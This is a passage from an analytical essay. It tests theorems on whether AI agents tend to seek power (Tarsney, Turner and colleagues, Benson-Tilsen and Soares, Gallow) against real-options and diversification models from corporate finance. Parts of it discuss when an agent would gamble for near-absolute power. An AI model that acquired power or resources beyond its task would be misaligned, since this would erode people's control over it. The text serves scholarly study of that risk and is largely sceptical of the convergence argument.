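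The model leaves out the cost of holding resources. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, resources are "never detrimental" because they can only add to the agent's freedom of action. This is true in their model because the agent can leave an unwanted resource unallocated and still have it at the next step. A company that buys a warehouse, by contrast, has to heat, guard and insure it. To include such costs, a modeller would have to change the rule that unallocated resources carry over for free.

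The length of a plan does not matter either, because only the final state counts. A plan that takes forty steps is as good as one that reaches the same state in four. The proofs for the Bit Universe rely on this. They show that a plan is not optimal by adding steps at the end in which the agent burns one more bit and switches another. By contrast, a firm with a γ of 0.9 that needed five years to sell the fan maker's machines would value the proceeds at 59 per cent of the same sum received today.

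In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state the condition behind these results. Having more options cannot lower the best attainable value if the existing options keep their value and the new ones bring no disadvantage. They note that acquiring resources in practice may take time or provoke a response.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications. Their agent is nearly omniscient, and it stands outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to model. The model can include other agents only if the main agent can somehow predict the effects of its actions in their regions.

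### Power as a set of probabilities

Tarsney's model defines power without listing resources. The agent faces a decision tree, a finite series of choices and chance events in which every path ends in an outcome, and it values only the outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow from a given point in the tree, including plans that involve tossing a coin, produces a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent has more power at that point when the set of distributions it can produce is larger.

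The onlooker treats the agent's goal as random. Tarsney assumes that shuffling the outcomes does not change how likely a goal is, that no range of goals has zero probability, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the option with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. The strength depends on what "larger" means:

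| Kind of power | When A gives more power than B | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every mix that B offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every mix that B offers lies inside A's set and not on its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A includes B once we relabel some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | B lies inside A, off the edge, once we relabel some outcomes | Strict |

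In the acquisitions example, the motor firm ends up leading the market for washing-machine, pump or lift motors. It could raise the chance of any one of these outcomes to 50 per cent by buying the valve maker, or to 80 per cent by buying the fan maker, with the other two outcomes sharing the remainder equally. With the fan maker, the firm could match any mix of chances that the valve maker allows and also shift that mix a little in any direction. This is interiority, so every firm that prefers one market to another does strictly better with the fan maker.

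The conclusion is weaker when one company's plans include all of the other's. If the fan maker offered the same plans as the valve maker and one more, many firms would have no use for the extra plan. These firms would be indifferent and might buy either company, so the onlooker could say only that the fan maker was the more likely choice.

Permuted inclusion resembles the "copies" in Turner and colleagues' theorems. It covers many more pairs of options, but it can leave the onlooker with no prediction at all. Tarsney shows this with a set of probabilities that would fit two acquisitions:

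| Purchase and plan | Pumps | Lifts | Washing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve maker, only plan | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Fan maker, plan 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Fan maker, plan 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the names "pumps" and "lifts" turns the valve maker's plan into the fan maker's plan 1, so the fan maker gives more power. But a firm that prefers pumps to lifts will buy the valve maker, one that prefers lifts will buy the fan maker, and the two preferences are equally likely. Plan 2 appeals only to firms that would have bought the fan maker anyway.

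In this model, costs are part of the outcomes, so leading the pump market with 50 million in the bank is a different outcome from leading it with 30 million. If the fan maker costs 20 million more than the valve maker, it no longer offers every outcome the valve maker does. Relabelling may restore the comparison, but only by pairing each firm that likes money with an imaginary firm that prefers less of it, much as the earlier proof swapped the building costs of the two plants.

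Tarsney argues that inclusion covers several of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed. If an agent is destroyed, only one mix remains, and the agent could usually have brought about the same mix by surviving and doing nothing. Free information cannot shrink the set of available mixes, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This gives the motor firm a reason to examine a target's accounts before buying, provided that the examination is free and the seller will wait.

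### What an agent would pay for power

These results also matter when gaining power involves risk. Tarsney describes an agent that can either accept a weak position or take a gamble that leads to a bad outcome with probability p and otherwise to a stronger position. If the position is stronger in the sense of interiority, every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will take the gamble when p is small enough. If it is stronger only in the sense of inclusion, some agents will take a small risk for it, while others will not take any risk.

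How small p must be depends on the goal. In the example of the acquisitions that offer 80 and 50 per cent, suppose that bidding for the fan maker carries a risk of ending up in the firm's least favourite market. A firm that values its favourite market at 1 and the other two at 0 will accept a risk of up to 37.5 per cent. A firm that values the three markets at 1, 0.9 and 0 will accept only about 18.5 per cent, because it has less to gain from more control.

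The onlooker can therefore predict that the firm would pay something for the stronger position, but not whether it would pay the seller's asking price. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research because they require assumptions about where an agent's goals come from.

### Options that no measure of power can rank

All four kinds of power leave many pairs of options unranked. An obvious remedy would be a single number, such as POWER, that ranks every pair. Tarsney proves that under his assumptions no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent. With three outcomes, his proof compares two options like these:

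- Buying the fan maker lets the firm rule out any one market and gives it a 1/2 chance of each of the others.
- Buying the valve maker lets the firm raise the chance of any one market to 3/5 and gives it a 1/5 chance of each of the others.

A firm that would be equally happy with anything except lifts buys the fan maker, which guarantees it a good outcome, while the valve maker gives it a 4/5 chance of one. A firm that cares only about lifts buys the valve maker, which gives it a 3/5 chance of a good outcome, compared with 1/2 for the fan maker. Tarsney's assumptions allow almost all firms to be of the first type, or almost all to be of the second. So whichever company a ranking puts on top, the assumptions permit a distribution of goals for which most firms choose the other.

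If we also assume that the value of each market is random in the same way as in the earlier examples of POWER, the fan maker is worth 0.625 on average and the valve maker 0.6. Two firms in three would choose the fan maker, namely those that value their middle market at more than a third of the way up from their worst to their best. But if every firm in an industry cared about only one market, all of them would buy the valve maker despite its lower average value.

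Economists face a similar gap when they rank menus by flexibility. A menu is at least as flexible as any menu it contains, but this rule cannot compare two menus when neither contains the other. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) shows that the complete ranking whose choices come closest to the rule counts the items on each menu. Counting does not distinguish the two acquisitions, because each offers three basic plans.

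### When power is nearly absolute

An agent's choices become easier to predict as one of its options approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever its goal, and an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty does almost as well. Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted by such a position unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek power.

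He contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people cannot hope for near-absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and rules out other things people may want, such as a quiet private life. Convergence may then be of little use for predicting what an agent will do. Acquisitions take place in this second kind of world. A purchase that let the motor firm lead any market it chose with 99 per cent certainty would seem to give it almost absolute power, but only because the example has three outcomes and omits everything else the firm cares about.

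A founder may also dislike takeovers in themselves. Tarsney accepts that if agents can have preferences about their own actions, no kind of power is absolutely convergent. He thinks weaker forms of convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it.

One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, each can have that power only if the others lack it. Two companies bidding for the same fan maker are in the second position, and neither can draw its decision tree without guessing how high the other will bid.

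## What finance models say flexibility and diversification are worth

The theorems do not show whether a stronger position is worth the seller's price to the motor firm. Finance researchers can calculate what it is worth because they also assume that the firm's goal is to be worth as much as possible to its owners. They treat the market as uncertain instead of the goal. The calculation is otherwise close to that of POWER, but it averages over possible states of the market instead of possible goals.

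The approach goes back to *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976), which appeared in a journal the following year and gave real options their name. Myers split a firm's market value into the value of its existing assets and the value of its opportunities to invest later. He compared such an opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the opportunity is to build a plant, the plant's cost corresponds to the fixed price, and the firm pays it only if the plant turns out to be worth more. Even an existing factory is partly an option, because it keeps its value only if the owner keeps choosing to maintain it and advertise its products.

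Myers added that the right to build a plant would be worth nothing if any company could build the same plant at the same cost, because competition would lower profits until the plant was worth no more than its cost. A firm's options are therefore valuable partly because other firms lack them. The theorems have no equivalent condition, since an agent's POWER in a single-agent model does not depend on what anyone else can do.

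### The price of a year's delay

Suppose the motor firm can build a pump-motor plant for 1,600 (amounts are in thousands of dollars). The plant takes no time to build and earns 200 this year. From next year it will earn either 300 or 100 a year forever, with equal probability, and the firm will learn which in a year. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and the firm cannot resell the plant. The dollar amounts are double those in an example by Pindyck.

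```
build now:    -1,600 + 200 + 200/0.10                  =  600
wait a year:  1/2 × (-1,600 + 300 + 300/0.10) / 1.10   =  773 (rounded)
```

In the first line, the plant earns an average of 200 a year from next year onwards, which is worth 200/0.10, or 2,000, today. In the second line, the firm builds next year only if profits rise to 300. If they fall to 100, the firm doesn't build, because the plant would be worth 1,100, less than it costs.

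Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest when a project is worth more than it costs. By that rule the firm should build now, since it gains 600. But building now rules out building later, and the second plan is worth 173 more. This difference is the value of the flexibility, so a firm that otherwise had to decide now or never should pay at most 173 for the right to wait. It would do equally well with a plant that cost 1,980 and could be postponed as with one that cost 1,600 and could not.

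If the firm waited a year and then built whatever happened, it would miss 200 of profit and save about 145 by paying the building cost later, so it would lose about 55. The right not to build in a bad market adds 227, which gives waiting its advantage of 173. The whole benefit therefore comes from being able to act on the news. For the same reason, the size of the good outcome doesn't change the advantage. If profits might rise to 500 instead of 300, both plans would be worth 1,000 more.

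The news must also be able to change the decision. If profits will be either 220 or 180, the firm will build in both cases, so it loses 55 by waiting. With the original profits, it should build at once if the plant costs less than about 1,283. Pindyck also calculates that the good outcome must be at least 88 per cent likely to justify building immediately.

Even a firm that doesn't mind risk should wait. Suppose the firm could sell its future output today at a fixed price. It could then build now and be certain of gaining 600, but it should still wait, because the right to build later is worth 773. Hedging removes the risk of a bad market, but it doesn't let the firm avoid building in one.

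If the firm could sell the plant after bad news, building now would become more attractive. In this example, building now would be exactly as good as waiting if the plant could be resold for 1,480, more than nine tenths of what the firm spent. At any lower resale price, waiting would be better.

The calculation used a 10 per cent interest rate without adjusting for how much investors dislike this particular risk. Option pricing can justify this. Suppose the plant makes two units of a traded product a year, and the price of a unit will go from 100 to either 150 or 50. An investor who owns the right to build the plant could borrow 17 units, sell them, and buy them back in a year. If the price rises, the right is worth 1,700 and buying back the units costs 2,550. If it falls, the right is worth nothing and buying them back costs 850. Either way, the investor owes 850 more than the right is worth,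 so the position has no risk and must earn the ordinary interest rate. After the fee for borrowing the units, it earns that rate only if the right is worth 773 today.

This argument depends on a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value. Oil companies have one, but a firm with a wholly new product may not. Such a firm can still compare its plans, but it has to choose a discount rate itself, and Pindyck points out that no theory determines the correct rate without further assumptions about what investors or managers want.

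### When to stop waiting

In the plant example all uncertainty disappears after a year. Most firms that wait a year find that the following year is uncertain as well, and they need a rule for when to stop. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived one for a firm whose right to invest never expires. The value of the finished project, V, moves up and down by random percentages. The firm can pay a fixed cost, I, at any time and receive the project. It should do so as soon as V reaches a threshold, V*:

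```
V* = I × β / (β - 1)

β = 1/2 - (r - δ)/σ² + √[ ((r - δ)/σ² - 1/2)² + 2r/σ² ]
```

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. The payout, δ, is the share of the project's value that its owner would collect each year and a waiting firm gives up. When V rises by 1 per cent, the value of the right to invest rises by about β per cent. The profit from investing at once, V − I, also rises by more than 1 per cent, but this percentage falls as V grows. The firm should invest when the two percentages are equal.

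With an interest rate of 4 per cent, a payout of 4 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, β is 2, and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should invest. If the project costs 100 million dollars and is worth 100 million, investing gains nothing, but the right to invest later is worth 25 million. At a value of 150 million, investing would gain the firm 50 million, but the right is worth 56.25 million, so the firm should wait. At 200 million, the gain from investing and the value of the right are both 100 million, and the firm should invest.

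The next table gives the threshold as a multiple of the cost for other payouts and volatilities, with interest still at 4 per cent.

| Payout forgone each year | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% | Volatility 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| 4% | 1.42 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| 2% | 2.43 | 3.41 | 4.84 |
| 0% | never invest | never invest | never invest |

Higher volatility makes the right to invest more valuable and also makes the firm slower to use it. In the bottom row, the payout is zero, so the project's entire return comes from a rise in its value, and the holder of the option benefits from that rise as much as the owner of the project would. The firm therefore loses nothing by waiting, and whatever date it picks, a later one is better. Similarly, a perfectly patient agent in a Markov decision process loses nothing by any finite delay, although it would lose everything by delaying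 for ever.

A firm may also lose an opportunity without warning, for instance if a rival brings out a better product. McDonald and Siegel show that the yearly chance of such a loss has the same effect as an equal increase in the discount rate. If V is otherwise as likely to rise as to fall, with interest at 4 per cent and volatility at 20 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of losing the opportunity each year lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.6 times the cost. A firm also has less reason to wait if it expects the project's value to decline. In one of their cases, the threshold is twice the cost when the firm expects no decline, but only 1.2 times the cost when it expects a decline of 5 per cent a year.

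Whether higher interest rates make a firm wait longer depends on what else changes. If the rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent and the payout stays at 4 per cent, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.37, because postponing the cost saves more. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's expected growth at zero, so the payout rises with the interest rate and the threshold falls to 1.77. Their version is closer to how the discount rate works in the theorems. Because the two results differ, a firm's "patience" should not be treated as a single quantity with a single effect.

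The journal version of McDonald and Siegel (1986) assumes that the option's owners dislike risk but hold well-diversified investments. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this line of work together in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. *The new option view of investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) is a short introduction that presents the approach as an answer to the shortcomings of the orthodox theory. By then researchers were also treating entry, exit, temporary closure and the choice of capacity as options. For example, the owner of a plant that can stop and restart at no cost has a new option in every period to pay that period's running costs and receive that period's output.

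### Spreading risk, and who gains from it

A firm that can wait avoids building in a bad market, while one that operates in several markets accepts that some will turn out badly and relies on the others to compensate. Suppose two businesses each pay either 0 or 100 with equal chances, independently of each other. A firm that puts all its money into one of them receives 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If it puts half into each, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation falls to about 35.

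Portfolio theory gives the general rule. If two businesses are equally risky, the variance of an equal mixture is

```
variance of the mixture = variance of one business × (1 + ρ) / 2
```

where ρ is the correlation between them. If they always rise and fall together, ρ is 1 and mixing them achieves nothing. If one always succeeds when the other fails, ρ is −1 and the mixture has no risk at all.

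This is a good reason for an investor to own both businesses, but a poor reason for one firm to own them, because shareholders can buy shares in two companies themselves. *Motives for Firm Diversification*, Briglauer's survey of the theory and evidence, calls this "home-made diversification". Shareholders who can do this cheaply have no reason to pay a firm to do it for them.

Lenders are a possible exception. In 1971 the finance scholar Wilbur Lewellen argued that when two firms merge and their earnings do not move together exactly, each firm's earnings help to secure the other's debts. This effect is known as coinsurance. Suppose the two businesses above are separate firms and each owes 40:

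| | Two separate firms, each owing 40 | One merged firm owing 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 1/2 for each firm | 1/4 |
| Lenders receive on average | 40 | 60 |
| Shareholders receive on average | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The merger makes the debt safer but creates no value. When one business succeeds and the other fails, the merged firm uses the successful one's earnings to pay the failed one's lenders. If the firms had stayed separate, shareholders could have walked away from the failed one. Kim and McConnell describe an unresolved controversy over such transfers from shareholders to bondholders in *Corporate Mergers and the Co-Insurance of Corporate Debt*. Shareholders can benefit if the merged firm borrows more or on better terms, but this raises the combined value of debt and equity only if debt has an advantage, such as lower taxes, or if default itself destroys value.

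A merger can also make default more likely. If each business owes 60 instead of 40, the merged firm owes 120, and one success is no longer enough to cover the debt. A failure in either business now puts the whole firm in default, so the chance of default is 3/4, compared with 1/2 for each separate firm. Bierman and Thomas (1974), in *A Note on Mergers and Risk*, had pointed out more generally that merging two independent firms does not always reduce risk.

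Myers had a different reason for doubting that diversified firms can or should borrow more. Debt discourages a firm from using its options. Suppose a firm with no other assets owes 50 and has a project that costs 100 and is worth 130. The project would add 30 to the firm's value, but shareholders would have to put in 100 and would keep only 80 after paying the lenders, so they will pass it up. Lenders foresee this when they set their terms, so the shareholders bear the loss when the firm borrows.

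Adding a second business can make this problem better or worse. Suppose two firms each owe 60, and all project values are net of cost. If the first firm's project is worth 50, its shareholders won't invest. If it merges with a firm whose project is worth 100, the two projects together cover the joint debt of 120, and the merged firm carries out both. But suppose instead the first firm's project is worth 70 and the second firm has no project worth starting. The first firm would invest on its own, but after a merger its project would have to cover 120 of debt, so the merged firm doesn't invest and 70 of value is lost. Myers concluded that diversification has no consistent relationship with the amount a firm can borrow.

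Firms with many options may have reason to borrow little. Myers and Read (2020), in *Real Options, Taxes and Financial Leverage*, calculate that the target debt ratio for an option to invest is almost always negative. A firm made up largely of opportunities should therefore owe less than one made up largely of working factories. Debt may discourage a firm from using the choices it already has, which complicates the view that borrowing power widens a firm's choices.

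### When lower risk means less option value

In the two-business example, the firm divided its resources before it knew the results. Suppose it can instead wait for the results and then move everything into the better business. It receives 100 unless both businesses fail, which happens a quarter of the time.

| Arrangement | Average result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one business | 50 | 50 |
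| Half in each, fixed in advance | 50 | 35 |
| Everything in the better one, once the facts are known | 75 | 43 |

The third arrangement has a higher standard deviation than the second, but no owner who wants more money would prefer the second. Each pays nothing if both businesses fail and 100 if both succeed. If only one succeeds, the fixed division pays 50 and the flexible firm pays 100, and this better result accounts for all of the increase in standard deviation.

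Lower volatility reduces the risk of a fixed division, but it also reduces the value of being able to move resources. If each business pays 40 or 60 instead of 0 or 100, a fixed division still averages 50, and its standard deviation falls to about 7. Being able to move resources raises the average only to 55. A firm that picks stable businesses to steady its earnings therefore gives up most of what it could have gained by switching between them.

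Moving resources costs money too. The firm gains 50 by switching in the half of cases where exactly one business succeeds. If retraining workers and moving machines costs 20, the average result is 65 instead of 75, and if it costs 50 or more, there is no gain. The calculation also assumes that the better business uses the added resources as productively as the ones it already had.

A shareholder cannot reproduce the third arrangement by trading shares. Once the facts are known, shares in the failed business are worth nothing, and selling them does not move its machines to the other business. The firms might reproduce it, however, if one sold or rented its machines to the other. Briglauer describes the economist David Teece's argument that a firm with a machine that can make two products need not make both, because it can rent out the spare capacity. Common ownership has an advantage only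 where such deals are difficult. Teece's two main cases are specialised equipment, which has few possible customers, and know-how that nobody can fully write down.

Investment is also hard to undo in these cases. A firm that buys a machine no outsider wants has sunk the whole cost, unless it has a second division that can use the machine, in which case it has sunk only part. Diversification can thus make an investment easier to reverse, and the motor firm could then reasonably build sooner than the threshold for a single-business firm suggests.

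Combining businesses can also destroy option value. Suppose two businesses will each turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal and independent chances, and a firm has the right to buy each for 50 after seeing the outcome. Each right gains the firm 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 25 on average, and the two together are worth 50. If the firm instead has a single right to buy both for 100, it gains only when both succeed. That happens a quarter of the time and yields 100, so the single right is worth 25. It is worth less than the two separate rights because the firm can no longer buy the good business without the bad one.

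The same loss occurred in the merger where each firm owed 40. Before the merger, each firm's shareholders had, in effect, the right to pay its lenders 40 and keep the rest of the firm's value. The two rights were worth 60 in total. After the merger, the shareholders had a single right, worth 40, to pay 80 and keep the rest of the combined firm's value.

A diversified firm does not always lose in this way, because a conglomerate that can close one division and keep the other still decides about each separately. The loss depends on how firmly the businesses are tied together, whether by joint debts or by a shared factory that has to run for both or not at all.

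### How a well-run firm can diversify and sell at a discount

Investors often value diversified firms below comparable groups of single-business firms, a gap known as the diversification discount. *Optimal Diversification* (Gomes and Livdan, 2002) shows that this discount can arise even when every firm diversifies only if doing so maximises its value to shareholders, so the discount alone does not prove that diversification wastes money.

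In their model, a firm can operate in one sector, in another, or in both:

```
sector 1 only  <--->  both sectors  <--->  sector 2 only
```

Each sector's productivity changes randomly over time. At the start of each period, the firm observes both productivity levels, then decides where to operate and how much to invest. A firm in one sector has to operate in both before it can move entirely to the other. Returns diminish as a firm puts more capital into one sector. Each sector has a fixed running cost, but a firm in both saves part of it by sharing overheads. The firm can later reverse any choice it makes.

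In the model, firms gain from diversifying because they save on overheads and capital that has become unproductive in one sector may do better in the other. The model leaves out managers who pursue their own interests. It also doesn't rely on risk reduction, since shareholders who can trade freely can spread risk themselves.

In a simplified, one-year version of the model, large firms diversify because they have more capital than one sector can use well. A firm's earnings in a sector, before fixed costs, are its productivity there multiplied by the square root of the capital it uses. The fixed cost is 20 for one sector and 36, instead of 40, for two. If productivity is 10 in both sectors, a firm with 9 units of capital earns 10 after fixed costs in one sector and about 6 in both, so it should specialise. A firm with 100 units earns 80 in one sector and about 105 in both, so it should diversify.

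Now suppose productivity in the second sector is only 5, and two firms each have 100 units of capital in the first sector. If either firm diversified, it would divide its capital optimally between the two sectors.

| Productivity in the firm's own sector | Profit in one sector | Profit in both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 75.8 | one sector |
| 6 | 40 | 42.1 | both |

Diversification raised the second firm's profit from 40 to 42, but someone comparing the two firms afterwards would see it earning less than a specialised firm of the same size, which earns 80. The diversified firm is worth less because its original business was weak, which is also why it diversified.

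Gomes and Livdan measure this effect in their full model using Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by its capital. In the benchmark case, q is 0.227 lower for diversified firms than for specialised firms of the same size. The gap is 0.183 if sharing overheads saves less, and 0.117 if the fixed costs are higher. The discount could therefore arise without any waste, but whether it did among real firms depends on how much weaker those firms were before they diversified.

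Gomes and Livdan also find a second source of discount, which remains after adjusting for both size and productivity. They compare one diversified firm with two specialised firms that together have the same capital. The diversified firm saves on overheads, but each specialised firm can later expand into the other's sector, and the pair's future choices are together worth more than the single firm's. If this difference exceeds the saving in overheads, the diversified firm sells at a discount. In a footnote, they describe the diversified firm as less flexible than the pair.

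The discount doesn't conflict with the theorems, because it comes from a different comparison. A firm already in both sectors can move to any of the three positions in the diagram, while a firm in one sector can move to only two. If the two firms have equal capital and face the same conditions, the model gives the firm in both sectors at least as high a value, as Tarsney's inclusion would lead us to expect. The discount appears when one diversified firm is compared with two specialised ones, which is the relevant comparison for an investor who could own both specialised firms.

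The second source depends heavily on the assumption that returns diminish within each firm's operation in a sector. Two specialised firms could then eventually run four operations between them, each with room to grow, while the diversified firm can run only two. If a conglomerate could set up another division in the same sector on equal terms, it would lose much less flexibility by being one firm. The explanation based on weak original businesses does not need this assumption.

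### Options that are worth more or less together

Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that most firms hold several options at once and that using or keeping one can change the value of the others. Some options are substitutes and others are complements, so valuing each one separately and adding up the results can give the wrong total.

The two rights to acquire a business for 50 are worth 25 each. If the firm has only enough engineers to run one business, it can use only one of them. It gains 50 if at least one business succeeds, so the pair is worth 37.5 instead of 50. POWER levels off for the same reason. If the firm has enough engineers for both, and owning the first business makes the second 20 cheaper to acquire, the firm saves 20 when both succeed, and the pair is worth 55.

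Related businesses are likely to interact in both ways. They compete for the same engineers, and what a firm learns in one can make it cheaper to enter the other. They also tend to prosper and fail together, which reduces the benefit of being able to switch. In the two-business example, if switching costs k and k is below 50, the average gain from being able to switch is

```
gain = (1 - ρ)/2 × (50 - k)
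```

The businesses a firm can most easily move its machines between may be the ones that fail at the same time. Washing machines and pumps might have a correlation of 0.6 and a switching cost of 5, for a gain of 9. Washing machines and an unrelated business might have a correlation of 0 and a switching cost of 40, for a gain of 5. But if the correlation between washing machines and pumps were 0.9, the gain from that pair would be only 2.25, less than the gain from the unrelated pair.

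In *The Value of Corporate Diversification*, Velasco González (2014) treats diversification as a sequence in which a firm acquires and exercises growth options, with each step depending on the ones before. On this view, shareholders cannot get the same options by owning shares in separate companies, because the options arise from running the businesses together. A firm that valued each step separately might overpay for a second way into a market it could already enter, or reject a first business whose main benefit was making the next one cheaper.

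## Which assumptions carry the result, and which of them firms meet

POWER and option value are both averages of the best of several outcomes, and the arithmetic can be identical. POWER averages over possible goals in a fixed world, reflecting an onlooker's lack of information about the agent. Option value keeps the goal fixed and averages over possible states of the market, about which the firm itself lacks information.

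### Uncertain goals and uncertain markets

Suppose a flexible plant can make pump motors or lift motors, and each market is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 a year, with all values equally likely. The better of the two markets is worth 2/3 on average, while a plant that can make only pump motors is worth 1/2 on average.

If the firm doesn't yet know what the markets will pay, flexibility is worth 1/6 a year to it. But if it already knows that pumps are worth 0.7 and lifts 0.3, a pump-only plant would give it the same 0.7 as the flexible plant, so it should pay nothing extra for the ability to make lift motors. An onlooker who doesn't know these values should still expect the flexible plant to yield 2/3 on average, but that expectation gives the firm no reason to buy flexibility.

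An agent that knows its goal and its world therefore gains nothing from spare options. The theorems imply only that the outcome it wants is more often on the branch with more options.

### What a known cost does to the count

A simple model illustrates how much the theorems' majority depends on flexibility being free. A focused business earns a yearly amount drawn at random between 0 and 1. A flexible business has k markets to choose from, each with its own random draw, and earns the highest of them. If flexibility is free, the flexible business does better in k/(k+1) of cases, because each of the k+1 draws is equally likely to be the highest and k of them belong to the flexible business.

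Now suppose flexibility costs a known amount, c, every year:

```
share of cases in which flexibility wins = k/(k+1) - c + c^(k+1)/(k+1)
```

The chance that a uniform random draw between 0 and 1 falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. So if the flexible business's earnings after costs were never negative, its chance of winning would equal their average, k/(k+1) − c. The last term of the full formula corrects for cases where those earnings are negative and the chance of winning is zero.

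| Markets to choose from (k) | Free | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 | Cost at which flexibility loses its majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 57% | 47% | 38% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 75% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 91% | 81% | 71% | 61% | 0.41 |
| unlimited | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0.50 |

With two markets, a cost of one fifth of the best possible income turns a two-thirds majority into a minority. If the cost exceeds half of the best possible income, no number of markets can restore the majority.

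These percentages mean different things under the two theories. Suppose k is 2 and the cases are different goals, and each firm knows its own. At a cost of 0.15, 52 per cent of firms choose flexibility, and at 0.2, 47 per cent do, so the higher cost changes few decisions. If the cases are instead market conditions that no firm can foresee, flexibility is worth the same amount, 1/6, to all firms with the same goal, so they all buy it at 0.15 and none buys it at 0.2. At either cost, some of them will later regret the decision.

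A one-time cost matters less to a more patient firm. With k = 2 and γ = 0.9, a single payment of 2 at the start is equivalent to 0.2 a year and leaves the flexible business with 47 per cent of cases. At γ = 0.99, the same payment is equivalent to 0.02 a year, and the share rises to 65 per cent. Patience does not reduce the effect of a yearly cost, so if maintenance costs 0.2 a year, the share is 47 per cent at every γ.

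The same method can count how often each of the motor firm's two original plants is the better choice when everyone knows their prices. Suppose each market's yearly profit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 million dollars. The flexible plant costs 20 million more to build, which at γ = 0.9 is equivalent to 2.2 million a year once production starts. It is the better choice in 68 per cent of cases, down from 75 per cent if both plants cost the same. At γ = 0.8 the share is 58 per cent, and when γ is below about 0.73 the specialised plant is better in most cases.

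### Why a known cost escapes the shuffling argument

The theorems' proof swaps rewards to pair each goal that favours the small branch with one that favours the large branch. Suppose the focused business earns 0.7 and the flexible one could earn 0.6 or 0.3. If flexibility is free, swapping 0.7 with 0.6 makes the flexible business the better choice.

With a known yearly cost of 0.2, the pairing fails. The focused business wins by 0.7 to 0.4 before the swap and by 0.6 to 0.5 after it. Both goals in the pair favour the focused business because we swapped the earnings but left the cost where it was.

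The theorems avoid this problem because their shuffles move costs along with profits. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when an observer knows the agent's reward function. They still compare the known function with its shuffles, including those in which the flexible plant is the cheap one. A firm that has a builder's quotation can rule those shuffles out.

The strict claim that the larger branch wins at least half of every orbit is false if flexibility has any known cost, however small. If all the possible earnings are within 0.01 of each other and flexibility costs 0.02, the focused business wins under every shuffle. The table still shows majorities for the larger branch at small costs only because the earnings in most random draws are further apart than that.

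### Delay and a limited life

Flexibility may delay earnings instead of costing money. If the flexible business starts earning d years later than the focused one but has no other disadvantage, it wins in γ^d × k/(k+1) of cases. With two markets, a γ of 0.9 and a delay of three years, the share is 49 per cent. At a γ of 0.99, the flexible business could start earning 28 years later and still win in more than half of cases.

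A firm that doesn't discount future earnings can still lose by waiting if it has a limited life. If both businesses close after T years, the flexible one earns for only T − d years. With two markets, the flexible business wins most cases only if T is more than 4d, so a three-year delay requires a life of more than twelve years. With three markets, T must be more than 3d. Adding more markets never reduces the required life below 2d, because a business that spends half its life preparing can at best match the focused one's average total.

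### Gallow on abilities that cost nothing

These calculations are relevant to the complaint that power gained without giving anything up is useful by definition. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, compares such power to free birthday candles. Free candles can't harm their owner and might help, but this doesn't show that intelligent machines will collect them.

He argues that if power means having more options, its usefulness no longer follows from the definition. Choosing from a long menu takes deliberation, and a person can reasonably prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up. People with fewer options may also become resentful or competitive. These drawbacks recur every year, like c, so patience does not reduce them.

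Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to earn it, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. Thorstad draws the same distinction. An argument that flexibility would help a firm reach its goals supports the claim that flexibility is useful, but to show that pursuing it is rational, the argument must also account for what the firm would have to give up to get it.

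One reply is that a very capable agent would face few downsides in acquiring power. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's goals. His answer seems too strong for downsides such as the use of time and materials, which better methods can reduce for many different goals. It is more convincing for downsides such as conflict that the agent dislikes.

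Defenders of the convergence claim can also accept that an agent must give something up to gain power, and argue that large gains are worth it. Tarsney takes this view of an agent offered nearly absolute power. The model partly supports him, because unlimited free choice raises average earnings from 0.5 to 1, enough to outweigh a considerable cost. But the gains level off, so an agent that already has ten markets should pay no more than about 0.09 a year for an unlimited number.

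Gallow's own calculations partly support the case for keeping options open. He imagines an agent whose desires are random, with no outcome likely to be better than any other. If it makes a single choice between two acts with different consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. A bias appears when one act leaves the agent a later choice. In his example, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose among later prizes. If there are five prizes in all, and its desires for them are independent and have the same distribution, it waits on the first day four times out of five, which is k/(k+1) again, with k = 4.

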